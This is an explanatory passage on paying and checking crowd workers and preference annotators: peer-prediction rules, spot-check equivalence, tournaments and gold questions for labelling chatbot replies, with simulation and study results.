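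Goel and Faltings prove that honest work is each worker's best choice whatever the others do, if the worker is accurate enough and β is large enough to compensate for the effort. The proof assumes that workers share very many tasks with their reference, use one strategy throughout a batch, and make errors that are independent given the true answer. If everyone guesses, no new worker can serve as a reference, so the requester has to keep giving out gold tasks.

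One simulation had 780 workers, hired in four rounds of 5, 25, 125 and 625. Each worker was equally likely to be honest, guess or reverse every label. Honest workers earned clearly more on average than the other two groups, even when there were only 30 gold tasks and only the first five workers received them.

Goel and Faltings also ran a preliminary study on Mechanical Turk with difficult yes-or-no questions about language. Workers under the new rule spent more time and answered more accurately. The extra time is encouraging because it is a fairly direct sign of effort, but a preliminary study is weak evidence that the rule would keep a large crowd working.

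Copying could undermine the rule because it breaks the assumption of independent errors. Suppose Ana and Ben both copy the chatbot from the earlier example, whose usual answers are right 70% of the time. Gold tasks correctly give Ben a J of 0.36. But Ana agrees with him so often that the equations give her a J of 2.25, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Unless the requester caps the estimate, she earns almost four times as much as an honest worker.

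In a related proposal, de Alfaro and colleagues arrange workers in levels. Trusted evaluators check the workers at the top level, and workers at each level judge those one level below. Honest work is then the only equilibrium, but the workers need to know their level. Goel and Faltings consider the arrangement unfair because workers near the top receive more accurate evaluations than those further down.

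### What is a peer worth in checks?

A correct answer key has a J of 1, while the average peer has a J of λ(2p − 1). Comparing every one of Ana's answers with a peer's under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule therefore gives her the same average incentive as checking a share λ(2p − 1) of them against the key and paying for matches beyond chance.

With 80% accuracy, comparing a worker's answers with those of a fully honest crowd gives the same incentive as checking 60% of them directly. If the crowd works on only a third of its answers, the equivalent checking rate is 20%, the same rate that made looking worthwhile in the first example.

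This comparison ignores luck, which Xu and colleagues include in a proposed measure called spot-check equivalence. It is the share of tasks a requester would have to check to match the peer-prediction rule's performance. A value of 1 means the rule does as well as checking every task, and 0 means it does no better than checking none.

Xu and colleagues measure performance in two ways. Sensitivity is how quickly a worker's average score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Burrell and Schoenebeck's measurement integrity is calculated here as the correlation between workers' scores and the quality of their reports. They prove that both measures give the same spot-check equivalence in a large crowd if quality and scores follow bell curves and workers' scores are independent.

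Luck matters most in a tournament, where the requester ranks workers by score and pays a fixed amount for each place. Tournaments avoid negative payments, and Xu and colleagues report that Zhang and Schoenebeck found they often motivate effort more cheaply than pay proportional to the score.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two workers competing for one prize. Each worker's effort e costs e², and the quality of the work equals effort plus chance variation with a variance of 1. The scoring rule adds noise with variance σ². If both workers make an effort of ξ, a little more effort raises a worker's chance of winning at a rate of 1 / [2√(π(1 + σ²))], while the cost of effort rises at a rate of 2ξ. For neither worker to gain from a small change, the prize must be

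4ξ · √(π(1 + σ²))

The prize must also cover the two workers' total cost of effort. Increasing σ² from 0 to 3 doubles the first amount, so better checks can reduce the prize the requester needs to offer.

In their main simulation, Xu and colleagues had 50 workers each label 50 tasks, with five workers and four possible labels per task. They took the error rates of careful workers from a Mechanical Turk dataset and paid each worker in proportion to the number of other workers they outscored. When workers put in 60% of full effort, Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than checking half of the tasks, while output agreement and a version of the Peer Truth Serum did better than checking 60% of them.

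The values were low when the crowd made little effort, because comparing workers with noisy peers makes their scores noisy. Correlated Agreement also did worse when each worker labelled fewer tasks. The determinant rule did poorly throughout because its scores vary widely.

Output agreement did well partly because the workers in the simulation could not exploit it by all giving the same answer. They reported whatever they saw, and low effort only added independent random labels. Spot-check equivalence therefore measures how well scores track effort, but not how well a payment rule resists coordinated guessing.

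Like the bonuses discussed earlier, tournaments can reward misreporting that makes a worker's score more variable. Zhang and Schoenebeck address this in a winner-take-all contest by adding noise to the scores, but Xu and colleagues warn that the noise may weaken the incentive to make an effort.

### Checking people's preferences

Checks are less informative when people can reasonably disagree, as they often do when choosing the better of two chatbot replies. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks a reply at random. The annotator agrees with an expert with probability (1 + kη)/2, where k measures how strongly the two tend to prefer the same reply.

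If 70% of people prefer one reply, and the annotator and the expert are both typical of them, k is 0.16. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, only slightly more often than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If β is 50 cents and the effort is worth 3 cents, the requester would have to check 75% of the answers. If 90% of people prefer one reply, careful annotators agree with the expert 82% of the time, and checking about 19% of the answers is enough.

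Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many checks a requester needs to tell careful annotators from less careful ones. In three of four real datasets, even the best possible test needed about 100 to 500 checks per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to relabel a few hundred of them each week. The researchers point out that a company with that many expert hours could have the experts do the labelling. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

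They suggest showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they give the same answer. This needs no expert and allows for differences in taste. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, the test separates them from annotators who answer at random much better than an expert can on close choices. But in the model, all low-effort annotators answer at random. Someone who always prefers the longer reply, or who copies a chatbot with stable answers, would pass easily.

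The form of payment also affects how many checks the requester needs. With a pass-or-fail bonus, annotators can aim just above the pass mark, and more checks let them aim closer to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this bonus with pay that rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure how far each falls short of what the requester could achieve if it could see annotators' effort directly. Quadrupling the checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half with a bonus.

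Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend avoiding close choices and using gold questions that have a clear answer but look like the others. To find such questions, they use a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer, and pick the pairs of replies for which its predictions are most certain. On most of the six datasets they tested, its predictions matched the recorded preferences for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth.

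They then asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer reply in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half of the participants received gold questions that the reward model had helped to choose. The other half received the same two pairs with an added instruction saying which reply to select. Anyone who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half of the base pay. The other seven pairs measured the quality of their work:

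| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The realistic questions distinguished better annotators from worse ones slightly more clearly, though the groups were small. The experiment does not show that either kind of question made people work harder, because everyone had gold questions and could earn the bonus. Measuring that would require a comparison group with no gold questions.

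Two of every nine answers went to gold questions, whose answers the researchers already knew, which is a large share for such a short job. With only two gold questions, someone who tosses a coin also passes both a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions for real use.

Even that many checks may do little to catch annotators who copy from a chatbot. The reward model picks questions that are easy for a program, so an annotator who copies a good chatbot will probably pass them.
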